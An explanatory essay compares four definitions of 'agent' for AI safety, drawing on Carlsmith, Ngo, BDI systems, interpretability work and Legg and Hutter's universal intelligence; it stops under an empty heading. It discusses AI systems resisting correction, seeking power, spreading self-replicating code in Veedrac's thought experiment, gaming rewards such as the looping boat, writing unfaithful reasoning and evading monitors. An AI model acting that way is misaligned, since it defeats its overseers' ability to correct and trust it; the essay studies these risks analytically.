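# Definitions of agency for AI safety: thinking, intelligence, observation–action loops and homeostasis

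## What a definition of "agent" has to do in AI safety

In artificial intelligence, an agent is roughly a system that acts on its own in pursuit of something, whereas a tool does nothing until somebody uses it. Researchers have applied the word to robots, game-playing programs and, more recently, language models (programs that learn to predict text) when other software gives them a web browser, a memory and the ability to run code. AI safety, the study of how AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it, relies heavily on the word because several of the field's best-known arguments are about agents.

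Beyond that rough sense, agreement ends. AI researchers commonly define an agent in one of four ways:

- An agent is something that thinks, in that it reasons about what to do before doing it. A traveller who compares two timetables and then picks the earlier train qualifies.
- An agent is something intelligent, able to solve problems and to learn to solve new ones. A new employee who masters an unfamiliar job in a week is an everyday case.
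- An agent is something that observes and acts in a loop, so that each action changes what it observes next. A driver on a winding road steers, looks at where the car now points, and steers again.
- An agent is something that returns to its state after a disturbance. The human body sweats in the heat and shivers in the cold, and so holds its temperature near 37 °C.

Healthy adults meet all four definitions, which is probably why people switch between them without noticing. But many machines meet only one of the four.

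### Thirty years of complaints about the word

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces the first indexed use of "agent" in AI to a 1973 paper by Carl Hewitt and two colleagues. Two decades later, Hewitt remarked that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses people who build agents just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses the rest of AI. The computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings repeated the remark in *What is an Agent?* (1994) and warned that "agent" might become a "noise" term, open to abuse and misuse. But they also wrote that agreement on terminology hardly matters if many people are building useful applications.

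Hyacinth Nwana, a researcher at British Telecom's laboratories, was more pessimistic. In *Software Agents: An Overview*, Nwana (1996) put the chance of a consensus definition at "nil", pointed to an author who counted fax redialling as a simple agent, and quoted two others who were waiting for some company to advertise its computer switches as "empowerment agents". Nwana preferred a version of the definition by intelligence, in which agents should be "disembodied bits of 'intelligence'" and the ability to learn is the mark of intelligence.

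Language models have made the confusion worse. Bent compares two papers on "agents" from the same AI conference. In one, the agents are language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and in the other they are programs that learn hide-and-seek in a simulated environment. Companies also define the term differently. Anthropic defines an agent as a system in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. LangChain, which makes software for building applications on language models, requires only that the model decide the application's control flow, meaning which step the program runs next. According to Bent, the confusion leads to benchmarks that measure different things under one name and policies that rest on obsolete definitions.

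Bent's remedy starts with three minimum requirements. An agent must change its environment in a lasting and measurable way, pursue goals through plans of several steps, and keep track of the state of its environment between interactions. A graded profile then describes how much of an agent the system is. Requirements like these would make papers easier to compare, but safety researchers have to ask whether the requirements separate dangerous systems from harmless ones.

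### Why safety researchers can't leave the word vague

In AI safety, the definition of "agent" determines which systems an argument is about. Someone who builds a booking system can test whether it makes bookings, but safety researchers often make claims about "agents" that nobody has built yet or that have behaved well so far. If a thermostat counts as an agent, then the prediction that people will build agents came true long ago, and the claim that agents will tend to seek power is false of nearly all of them.

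The definition also determines which systems get tested, since laboratories and government institutes can examine only a limited number closely. And it directs attention to particular mechanisms inside a system. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that developers can intervene on each condition an AI must meet before it seeks power, for example by limiting its ability to plan or its knowledge of its own situation. They can do that only if the definition names properties that someone could look for.

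Some writers hold that the case for AI risk needs no concept of agency. Carlsmith grants that the risk can be stated without one, but thinks the best argument for expecting the catastrophe is about systems that plan in pursuit of objectives.

### What Carlsmith's argument requires

Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, calls the argument in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) a leading formulation of the worry. Roughly, the argument is that power, meaning whatever helps with a wide variety of objectives, is useful to almost any planner, so a planner with the wrong objectives has a reason to gain power and to keep it when people object. If such systems are capable enough, and enough of them fail in this way, humanity could permanently lose control. The argument covers systems with three properties.

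Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and strategy in business, politics or the military. A system doesn't need all-round human ability to qualify, and a collection of smaller systems can qualify together.

Agentic planning means that a system uses a model of the world to form plans that serve its objectives, and carries those plans out. A clear example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. Carlsmith counts any system, whatever its algorithm, that comes close enough to planning for people to predict its behaviour by assuming that it plans. By this standard, AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, is an agentic planner, but thermostats, bottlecaps and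 forest fires are not. A system that can only answer questions may count. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not count unless it chose those words to advance an objective of its own.

A system has strategic awareness if the models it plans with are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining and keeping power over people. A rough test is whether the system could predict, about as accurately as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from switching it off, and would use that knowledge in its plans. AlphaGo fails this test because it models only the game of Go. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) pairs strategic awareness with situational awareness, which means that a system knows it is an AI and knows whether it is in training or in use.

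Agentic planning is a weaker condition than it sounds, because Carlsmith allows plans for a single action, objectives that change with circumstances, and systems that have no objective between tasks. The condition doesn't imply that a system will keep going when someone tries to stop it, which the argument requires. He writes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to avoid the clean-up. A system that doesn't seek power can do a great deal of harm, but the harm is limited by the power it already has, and people have a good chance of noticing and containing it.

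In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith made more of the argument's implicit conditions explicit. Planning must drive the system's behaviour, and its search for plans must include options that involve going rogue. The system must care about outcomes in the world, and about consequences far enough ahead for stolen power to be useful. It must also stick to a plan long enough to carry it out. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might in principle benefit from breaking into extra computers, but it may not have the time. Four years earlier, Carlsmith had judged that the AI systems of the time lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. By 2025 he thought existing AI agents already met many of these conditions.

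### What Ngo adds

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a similar case in 2020 in *AGI safety from first principles* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). One of his premises, as *Distilled—AGI Safety from First Principles* reproduces it, is that very intelligent AIs "will be autonomous agents which pursue large-scale goals". Ngo thought the existing theories of agency too loose to support this. One can describe practically any behaviour as maximising some quantity, for instance, so calling a system a maximiser says little about what it will do next. He broke goal-directed agency into six abilities instead:

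- self-awareness, the understanding that the system is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world;
- planning, the consideration of many possible courses of action, long ones among them;
- consequentialism, the choice between plans by the value of their outcomes;
- scale, a sensitivity to effects that are distant in space and time;
- coherence, the whole system's working towards the one plan it judges best;
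- flexibility, the adapting of plans when circumstances change.

Ngo offers the list only as a starting point. The abilities come in degrees. A calculator probably has none of them. A satellite navigation system that reroutes drivers around traffic is consequentialist to a limited extent. A very advanced language model might have a detailed picture of the world that doesn't include itself, and so lack self-awareness.

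The two lists cut up the same ground differently. Carlsmith calls AlphaGo an agentic planner and then sets it aside for want of strategic awareness. On Ngo's list the same program would do well on planning and badly on self-awareness and scale, so it would simply be less of an agent. They differ over the label and would presumably agree about the danger, which is a reason to ask about the properties directly. Taken together, their arguments rely on five, the risk-relevant properties:

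| Risk-relevant property | What it means | Where Carlsmith has it | Where Ngo has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent goal pursuit | Working towards an outcome despite obstacles, including people's attempts to correct or stop the system | Objectives, sticking to a plan, resistance to being stopped | Consequentialism, coherence, flexibility |
| Long-horizon planning | Choosing actions for their effects far ahead | Agentic planning, long enough time horizon | Planning, scale |
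| Strategic awareness | An accurate enough model of its own situation, and of the people and institutions around it, to plan with | Strategic awareness | Self-awareness |
| Generality | Competence across many kinds of task and situation | Breadth of the world model | General intelligence |
| Reach | How much of the world the system can change with the means it has, with or without people carrying out its outputs | Power-granting tasks, power already held | Power that humans hand over |

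The case for including generality is the weakest, because Carlsmith's condition on capability would admit a system that was excellent at hacking and poor at everything else. But such a system would still need a broad understanding of the world to see how power would be useful, and Ngo writes entirely about AI of general ability. Reach differs from the other items because neither Carlsmith nor Ngo counts it as part of agency. Carlsmith says explicitly that an agentic planner need not have any particular opportunities for action. A catastrophe would still require such opportunities, and Ngo notes that an AI could become powerful without ever aiming at power, because people gave it control.

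The five properties identify systems to which the arguments about AI risk are worth applying, but a system with all five may still be safe. Ngo notes that a highly agentic AI whose goal was to remain subordinate to humans might never try to gain influence. Carlsmith adds that a system will go rogue only if it judges that option better than its alternatives, given the odds of failure.

### Two ways for a definition to fail

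A definition of "agent" produces a false positive when it counts a system as an agent even though the system has few of the risk-relevant properties. One example, which Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, is a forest fire. A fire brings about a certain kind of outcome fairly robustly, so it meets many proposed definitions of agency. It is dangerous and can spread over an enormous area, but it has no model of the fire brigade and makes no plans against it, so the arguments about power-seeking do not apply to it.

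A false negative is a system that fails the definition although it has many of the properties. Carlsmith describes a company that automates its chief executive's planning with several separate programs. One predicts how a plan would affect long-term earnings, another generates plans that score well on that prediction, a third estimates whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks for further systems. None of the programs is trying to run the company. Together they plan with strategic awareness, but someone who checked each program separately would find no agents.

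A false positive might waste a month on testing a harmless system, but a false negative leaves a dangerous system unexamined, and the mistake may come to light only when the system acts. That is a reason to prefer a definition that is too wide to one that is too narrow. Carlsmith leans the same way in setting his threshold for capability. He includes some systems that may not be very threatening, and doubts that any threshold is both necessary and sufficient for risk. However, a wider definition makes it more likely that agents will exist and less likely that any given agent is dangerous, so it only moves the doubt from the first claim to the second. A definition that covers every system with a feedback mechanism also wouldn't help an institute that can test twenty systems a year decide which ones to test.

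Neither error need matter to people who use the word for other purposes. Jennings and Wooldridge define an agent as a computer system, situated in an environment, that can act there autonomously "in order to meet its design objectives". This is sensible for engineers, whose job is to meet those objectives, but awkward for AI safety, where the feared system is one whose own goals differ from the objectives its designers had in mind, a distinction Ngo insists on.

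*Modelling the Threat from AI*, a journal article, argues that bacteria and slime moulds had robust agency long before cognition evolved, and that safety research should instead use measurable criteria drawn from the definition of life. The danger it considers is a self-reproducing, energy-seeking digital organism that falls well short of superintelligence (intelligence far beyond any human's). If that is the main danger, the five properties are the wrong test, since such an organism could spread without long plans or any grasp of human institutions. Carlsmith concedes that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer analogy to power-seeking AI than nuclear waste is, but holds that they too lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence. People would at least have the advantage of foresight over a threat that can't anticipate its opponents.

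In the forum post *Agency is not a natural kind*, SJ argues that questions about a system's agency are really questions about how it makes decisions and acts on them, and that "agency" is a summary that is useful for some purposes and misleading for others. A definition that fails for safety may therefore still work well for engineers or biologists.

We can settle which of the four definitions serves safety best only by testing them on particular systems. A language model that only answers questions tests the definition based on thinking, and a chess engine and an idealised learning machine test the one based on intelligence. A thermostat and a language model with tools test the observation–action loop. The tests for homeostasis, the return to balance after a disturbance, are a bacterium and the homeostat, a machine that the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built in the 1940s to restore its own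 balance. We then apply all four definitions to the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

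## Agents as thinking entities, tested on a language model that only answers questions

If an agent is something that thinks, a basic language model is an awkward case, because it seems to reason a great deal but does nothing except reply. Given a question, it produces an answer a word or part of a word at a time, then stops. It can't browse the web or run programs, and it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Whether it counts as an agent by this definition depends on what "thinking" means, and philosophers and computer scientists have given the word several fairly exact senses.

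### Beliefs and desires as causes

Philosophers came to agency by asking what separates an action, such as raising an arm, from an event, such as an arm jerking in a spasm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the usual answer the standard theory. Roughly, people act intentionally when their beliefs, desires and intentions cause their behaviour in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" rules out accidents. Suppose a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire caused the man to fall, but he didn't drop him intentionally.

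The core of the theory comes from a 1963 paper by Donald Davidson, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson writes that whenever someone does something for a reason, the person has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that this action is of that kind. A pro attitude can be anything from a lifelong moral principle to a passing whim. Davidson calls the pair the primary reason and argues that it causes the action. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. Unknown to him, he also alerts a prowler outside. Flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are two descriptions of the same action, but his reason explains only why he flipped the switch.

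Davidson insists that a reason explains an action only if it caused the action, because people can have one reason to do something and do it for another. An employee with an early meeting may leave a party at ten purely out of boredom. To explain why the employee left, we need to find the state of mind that caused it, not just one that would make sense of it. The same problem arises with machines that generate explanations of their own behavior.

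### Programs built out of mental states

Computer scientists borrowed this vocabulary to build things. *Agent-oriented programming* (Shoham, 1993) defines an agent as an entity "whose state is viewed as consisting of mental components". It proposes writing programs as sets of agents that have beliefs, capabilities, choices and commitments, and that send each other requests, offers and promises. In one of its scenarios, a welding robot called Calvin turns down an urgent order for four cars because it has already promised ten to a colleague.

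The word "viewed" is important there because Shoham says that agenthood is in the mind of the programmer and that people can describe anything in mental terms. For example, one can treat a light switch as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to. This description is coherent but gains us nothing, since we already have a simpler mechanical account.

To stop programmers from using mental terms arbitrarily, Shoham sets three conditions for calling part of a machine a belief: a precise theory of belief that roughly matches the everyday notion, a demonstration that the component obeys the theory, and a demonstration that the theory is of real use in analysing or designing the machine. His model example is computer networks. Engineers naturally say that one processor doesn't yet "know" that the network is back up, and a formal logic of knowledge let them prove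 things about such networks that would have been very cumbersome to state otherwise.

The best-known architecture of this type is belief–desire–intention, or BDI. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, explain it with OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. Beliefs are the system's information about the world, such as the wind at various points, and they may be out of date. Desires are its objectives, which can conflict: it may be impossible to land one aircraft at 19:00 and another at 19:01 while also getting the most out of the runway. Intentions are the courses of action it has settled on. Each aircraft has a software agent of its own, and the program behind such an agent repeats a short cycle. If the headwind strengthens while an aircraft is due to land at 19:00, the cycle would go roughly like this:

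1. The program reads its queue of new events, finds the wind report, and lists the available options, such as flying faster or taking a shorter path.
2. It deliberates, which means that it selects an option by some standard, for instance the path that arrives on time with the least fuel.
3. It adds the chosen path to its intentions.
4. If an intention calls for an action at that moment, it acts, here by issuing an instruction to change speed.
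5. It collects whatever events have occurred in the meantime.
6. It drops desires that it has satisfied and intentions that it can no longer carry out, and begins again.

Beliefs and desires determine which option is best, but the wind can change while the program is still calculating. A program that recalculates everything at each change may never act, while one that never reconsiders will carry out a plan that has stopped making sense. Storing the current plan as an intention lets the program reconsider only when something important has changed. Rao and Georgeff took this idea from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that intentions have a distinct role in human planning and can't be reduced to beliefs and desires.

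The designer then chooses how firmly a system holds to its intentions. A "blindly committed" agent refuses any change to its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its commitments. A "single-minded" agent gives up a plan when its beliefs change, and an "open-minded" one also gives it up when its desires change. The part of OASIS that schedules landings is single-minded. It keeps to a sequence until all the aircraft have landed or it believes the next one can't land at its scheduled time.

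For AI safety, the commitment setting matters more than the architecture. An open-minded agent and a blindly committed one both have beliefs, desires and intentions, but if the operators replace the objective halfway through a task, the first drops the old plan and the second carries on. Carrying on is close to what people fear when they talk about AI resisting correction. OASIS is a false positive because it satisfies the definition by construction but has no model of the people who could switch it off. It plans one landing at a time and represents aircraft, wind and runways.

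Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, distinguish a "weak" and a "strong" notion of agency. Under the weak notion, an agent is a computer system that operates without direct human intervention, interacts with other agents, responds to changes in its surroundings and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. The strong notion adds that people think of the system, or build it, using concepts they usually apply to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. They suggest that describing an agent requires at least one attitude that carries information, such as a belief, and at least one that guides action, such as a desire.

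### What goes on inside an answering model

A model that only answers questions fails the strong notion because it fails the weak one. It acts only in response to questions, never on its own initiative. Similarly, Chai and Railton (2025) report in *Agency in Humans and AI* that people don't typically call AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, an agent, because it only predicts.

But these verdicts depend on what the model does, and the first definition is supposed to be about thinking, so applying that definition requires looking inside the model. A model that answers chemistry questions correctly must hold something that works like information about chemistry, but it is much less clear that anything in it works like a desire or a plan.

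Some of the best evidence that language models plan comes from verse. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, examines how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. The researchers built a more readable approximation of the model's internal calculations from "features" that mostly correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced which features influenced which. When they gave the model a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it had written a word of the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". The model was therefore representing possible rhymes before it began the line, although a model that produces text one word at a time could in principle look for a rhyme only at the end.

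They then tested whether these features mattered by changing them. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", and such insertions worked in about 70 per cent of the poems they tried. So the chosen word was active early and shaped the words before it. The researchers cautioned that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they examined, so the rhymes show that the model can plan ahead but not how often it does.

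This evidence meets Shoham's three standards fairly well. The theory of planning behind it is informal, but the intervention shows that the component behaves as a plan should, and the idea of a plan helped the researchers predict what the model would write. The evidence also meets Davidson's requirement of a cause. The switch from "rabbit" to "habit" is a modest example of reaching the same end in another way. However, the plan covers only one line of verse. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the model has a goal of rhyming when nobody has asked for a poem, or that it keeps any goal from one answer to the next.

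The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two main views on whether states like these could amount to beliefs and desires. Instrumentalists, who follow Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", hold that it is right to attribute beliefs and desires to a system whenever doing so helps to predict it, and they see no obvious obstacle to attributing them to a machine. Realists, who include most supporters of the standard theory, require the system to have internal states that really represent something and to be able to combine those states in reasoning. A person reasons this way when they want a drink, believe there is water in the kitchen and conclude that they should go there.

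A realist could accept every result in the rhyming study and still deny that the model wanted anything. The philosopher Kim Sterelny has argued that drives, which represent nothing, can sometimes explain an animal's behaviour as well as desires can. Similarly, one could say that the feature for "rabbit" simply makes certain words more probable. I suspect this is harder to maintain for a state that stands for a particular word several words in advance, but the realist can always ask for more evidence. Davidson thought that only humans have beliefs and desires, because having them requires language. In his day that requirement excluded both dogs and computers, but it no longer easily excludes a system that writes couplets.

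The two camps would agree on what happens if someone suppresses a feature, but they disagree about what it takes for a state to represent something. The encyclopedia calls that question one of the most controversial in the philosophy of mind. More experiments will narrow the disagreement but probably won't end it.

### An answer that acts once somebody runs it

Even if the instrumentalists are right and the answering model thinks, it can do almost nothing on its own except put words on a screen. If thinking made something an agent in the sense that matters for risk, a brilliant model that could not act would be as concerning as one that controlled a bank account. The obvious reply is to call the answering model safe and worry about the one with the bank account.

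In 2022 the pseudonymous writer Veedrac argued against that reply with a thought experiment, *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*. It starts with a text-predicting model that lacks nearly every trait people worry about. The model has no wants, because training never rewarded it for having any. It has no memory and can't think for longer than the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought. It has no picture of itself as a particular machine in a particular place, and it can tell that it is a language model only from the prompt. But it is excellent at judging what makes a good answer.

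The owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The owner asks for a better way. This time the model answers with a short program, which does the following when somebody runs it:

1. It asks a copy of the model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips.
2. For each idea, it asks another copy to write code that carries the idea out.
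3. It runs that code, whatever the code happens to be.

The model could write this without a secret purpose, because it only had to draw on the facts that language models can turn simple ideas into working code and that trying many ideas is a good way to get paperclips. It had no information about how its owner ran it, so it made up a plausible name for the command that calls the model. In Davidson's terms, the model had no reason to build an agent, just as the man who flipped the switch had no reason to alert the prowler.

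The owner reads the program and declines to run it. Veedrac then considers what would have happened if the owner had run it. The code might have crashed, or placed a dozen annoying orders. In the worst case, one copy of the model outputs that the copies are badly coordinated and suggests keeping track of the remaining time, which requires another copy to rewrite the program that called it. The rewritten programs write more programs and spread to other machines, using information in the owner's files. One branch starts storing its results in a database, outperforms the others and shuts them down. The model is no cleverer than before, but the system that has grown around it persistently pursues paperclips and protects itself. Veedrac compares this with evolution, which produced humans and their ambitions without having any itself.

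Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from the quality of the answers, because a system that is very good at general tasks can find dangerous methods. A few clumsy scripts can carry out the actions, as long as they keep asking the model questions. Prohibitions don't help much in the story. When told not to call itself, the model recommends calling a different model. Even when limited to giving advice, it helps the owner invent self-replicating machines for a paperclip factory, and anybody who then sends the factory the wrong instructions can cause a catastrophe.

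The early part of the story now looks realistic. A program that repeatedly calls a language model and runs the code it writes is a common way to build AI agents, though people usually write the program on purpose. The later part is a chain of guesses, as Veedrac's own list of milder outcomes suggests. Each step requires the code to work in surroundings the model has never seen, and the owner to leave it running. Veedrac also claims that all models will eventually kill people by way of agents, whatever they start out as. The story doesn't support such a strong claim, because it shows one route and gives no reason to think people will always take it.

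Veedrac concedes the strongest counterargument, that the owner could read the answer and decline to act on it, and nothing tried to change the owner's mind. Declining might have been much harder if an intelligent agent had wanted its program run. So it does matter whether a model has aims of its own, even though the absence of aims isn't enough for safety. The thinking and the acting can also happen in different systems. The answering model has generality and indirect reach through the people who follow its advice, while the running program has persistence. Someone who examined only the model for beliefs and desires could find nothing wrong and overlook the combination of model and program.

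### Acting without deliberating

The definition can also exclude too much, because plenty of capable behaviour involves no deliberation. People drive home along familiar roads without considering each turn of the wheel, and jazz musicians respond to each other faster than they could reason about it. Some philosophers conclude that beliefs and desires have no place in explaining such skills. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the standard theory reply that skilled behaviour usually serves a longer-term aim. For example, the driver steers without deliberating in order to carry out a decision to go home.

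That reply is harder to use for a machine that has learned a game by trial and error. Such a machine learns a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into what it does next. In a 2023 essay on AI risk, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite Gato, a single neural network that learned to play video games, handle text and work with images. They write that Gato has nothing like beliefs and desires with which to reason about what to do. It maps inputs to outputs, and it is often hard to explain why it does a particular thing.

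Policies can nevertheless pursue things persistently. In one experiment that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe, researchers trained a system to collect apples in a simple grid world full of monsters, where shields protected it from attack. When they moved it to a world without monsters, it kept collecting the now useless shields. In another, a system learned to open chests in a world where keys were scarce. When it was moved to a world with many keys and few chests, it collected keys as if they were valuable in themselves. A third system was supposed to win a boat race but earned points for hitting targets along the course. It found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets indefinitely, and it never finished the race.

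None of these systems visibly deliberated, so a strict reading of the definition excludes them all. Yet it is very hard to describe their behavior without saying they wanted something. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves write that training gave the first system an intrinsic desire for shields, shortly before denying that Gato has anything like a folk psychology.

These false negatives are mild because the systems are nearly harmless. The boat can't affect anything outside its game, and the shield-collecting agent has no representation of being watched. Gato is more general, but nothing suggests that it understands its own situation. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the future would be much less safe if it contained sophisticated descendants of Gato that handle physical objects without ever stating a plan in words. A rule that exempted systems that don't deliberate would exempt these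 descendants, though Carlsmith's looser standard for planning would still cover them.

A lack of visible deliberation is also only weak evidence that a system isn't planning. Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't write down its plan to use the word "rabbit", and researchers found the plan only by examining the model's internal calculations. We can't be confident about what a similar search inside a large game-playing policy would find.

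### Disputed inner facts and a decision about release

Suppose a company has to decide whether to let a new model read and send its customers' email. If the rule is that agents need extra safeguards, and an agent is something with beliefs and desires, the people deciding have to settle whether the model has any. An instrumentalist among them says it does, because attributing goals to it is a good way to predict its behaviour. A realist says nobody has shown this. They may agree about all the test results, and better evidence won't help much if they disagree about what would count as evidence.

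Some versions of the definition also make agenthood depend on how people understand or describe a system. Wooldridge and Jennings describe an agent as a system whose simplest consistent description requires talk of beliefs and desires, and they observe that we need such talk less as we understand the system better. A model could therefore stop being an agent because researchers had worked out its mechanism, even if its behaviour had not changed. Shoham's version allows something similar because it makes agenthood depend on how the programmer chooses to analyse and control the program. This is harmless in engineering, but in a safety rule it would let a developer change a model's classification by changing its description.

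Chai and Railton offer a more workable account, in which agency is a profile of seven capacities that each come in degrees: representing the environment, having goals, forming expectations about the value of actions, deciding, planning and monitoring oneself, learning from results, and doing all this without outside control. A tester can measure some of these, such as planning, by setting tasks, without first deciding whether the system has a mind. But the profile alone isn't enough to tell where the danger begins. A robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room scores low on these capacities but still counts as an agent to some degree.

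The direct questions are better for deciding whether to release the model. Testers can tell it to stop halfway through a task and see whether it does, measure how well it predicts what its overseers will do, and list what it could change with access to somebody's email. These tests also have difficulties, since a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. But people who disagree about the model's desires can at least agree on how to score the results.

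### Reading plans before they become actions

Inner states have a great advantage over behaviour as evidence because they come first. A test of behaviour shows what a system did, perhaps after it has caused harm. If overseers could read the system's thoughts, they could learn of a dangerous plan before the system acted on it. This is a serious reason to care about thinking, and some AI systems already write much of their thinking down.

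Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini base their case on "language agents". In these systems, the software around a language model, called a harness, keeps files of the system's beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary English. It gives the relevant sentences to the model, which writes a plan, and the system acts on it. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents each have a written backstory and a growing record of memories. One resident, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day asking his neighbours for their votes. His reasons can be read in his file. The design of language agents is close to the BDI architecture, with a language model doing the deliberation.

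They argue that such systems are easier to make safe for two connected reasons. First, people can state the goal in words instead of encoding it in a points system. The boat circled in its lagoon because points were a poor proxy for winning, whereas a language agent told to win the race would understand what that meant. Second, people, perhaps with the help of a weaker AI, can search the written plans for signs of power-seeking and stop the system in time.

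To show how much this might matter, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from Carlsmith's estimates, which imply about a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI, once built, leads to a catastrophe through loss of control. On their more optimistic figures, language agents reduce that chance to about 0.05 per cent, and on their more cautious ones to about 1.9 per cent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use these figures to illustrate what "very substantially" might mean, and they say they find precise probabilities difficult to assign.

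The argument depends on the written thoughts causing the action, which is Davidson's point about causes again. A model may write a sensible reason for an answer it reached in some other way. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss an experiment in which Miles Turpin and colleagues put hints about the answer into their questions. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes produced a chain of reasoning that supported the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini weren't much troubled, partly because they tried similar questions on GPT-4 and didn't see the effect. This was an informal check on one model, so it only weakly supports a general claim about later models.

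They also assumed that the language model wouldn't know its words were driving an agent, so it would have no motive to write anything misleading. That may have been reasonable in 2023, when people mostly built agents by wrapping software around a general-purpose chatbot. Companies now train models specifically to carry out long tasks with tools, and a model trained this way almost certainly has information about how its output is used. Such training also rewards success at the tasks, which brings back the problem of rewards that poorly match what people want.

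Overseers also can't count on models' written reasoning staying readable. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak and colleagues warned that further training that rewards only results could push the reasoning away from plain English, and that future models might do more of it internally, without words. Developers who want to keep checking on models this way would have to deliberately preserve readable reasoning, possibly accepting worse performance.

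Legible reasoning is therefore worth building into AI systems, but it is a poor criterion for defining agents because it would exclude any system that plans without writing its plans down. An overseer who finds a model writing about how to disable its monitoring has an excellent reason to stop the model, but the absence of such writing is weaker evidence of safety, because the model may have a plan it hasn't written down.

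## Agents as intelligent entities, tested on a chess engine and an ideal learner

Defining agents as intelligent systems avoids the question of whether a model has beliefs or desires, because researchers can judge intelligence from behaviour. A program that keeps beating strong chess players is good at chess, however it works internally. The definition also seems to suit AI safety, since the systems people fear are very capable. But it is only as clear as the concept of intelligence it relies on, and researchers who have tried to define intelligence precisely disagree about some important cases.

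### A chess engine that plays better than any human

On a narrow reading, a system is intelligent if it solves problems that people find hard. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, quote such a definition from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. For decades the standard hard problem was chess. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, recalls that many people in the 1970s thought chess required the full range of rational thought, so a program that mastered it would have to plan and learn as people do. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, largely by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves. Neither the machine nor what its builders learned from making it carried over to anything except similar board games.

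A modern chess engine plays far better than any human, so it easily passes the narrow test. Within a game, it also has limited forms of two of the risk-relevant properties. It works towards checkmate against an opponent who is trying to prevent it, and it picks moves for their effects many turns later. But it represents only pieces and squares. If somebody closes the program while it is winning, the engine has no information that they exist and no move that would stop them. *AGI isn't just a technology*, a forum post, places such a program low on a spectrum of agency, because people made it to play well and it can make moves to do so.

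That is a fair description of the engine, but testing every superhuman game-playing program for safety would waste the testers' time, so the engine is a false positive for the narrow reading. Most obviously, it lacks generality. Legg and Hutter write that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

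### Scoring a system across every environment

Legg and Hutter set out to build generality into the definition of intelligence. According to Chollet, they condensed some 70 published definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed this definition mathematically.

In their set-up, an environment sends a system an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the system replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one every time. If the coins are biased, a good learner notices after several rounds and changes its guess. Most games, puzzles and exams fit this pattern.

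The system's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence, is a weighted sum of the rewards it would earn in every such environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

- π (pi) stands for the system, or more exactly for its policy, which gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ (mu) stands for one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any such history.
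- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the system can expect to earn in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a long random string usually has no short description.
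- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

The weights are necessary because E has infinitely many members, which can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but the correct answer on an intelligence test is 10. A system that favors simple explanations will do well on average under these weights.

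*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A small calculation shows how much depends on that appeal.

### A specialist and a generalist

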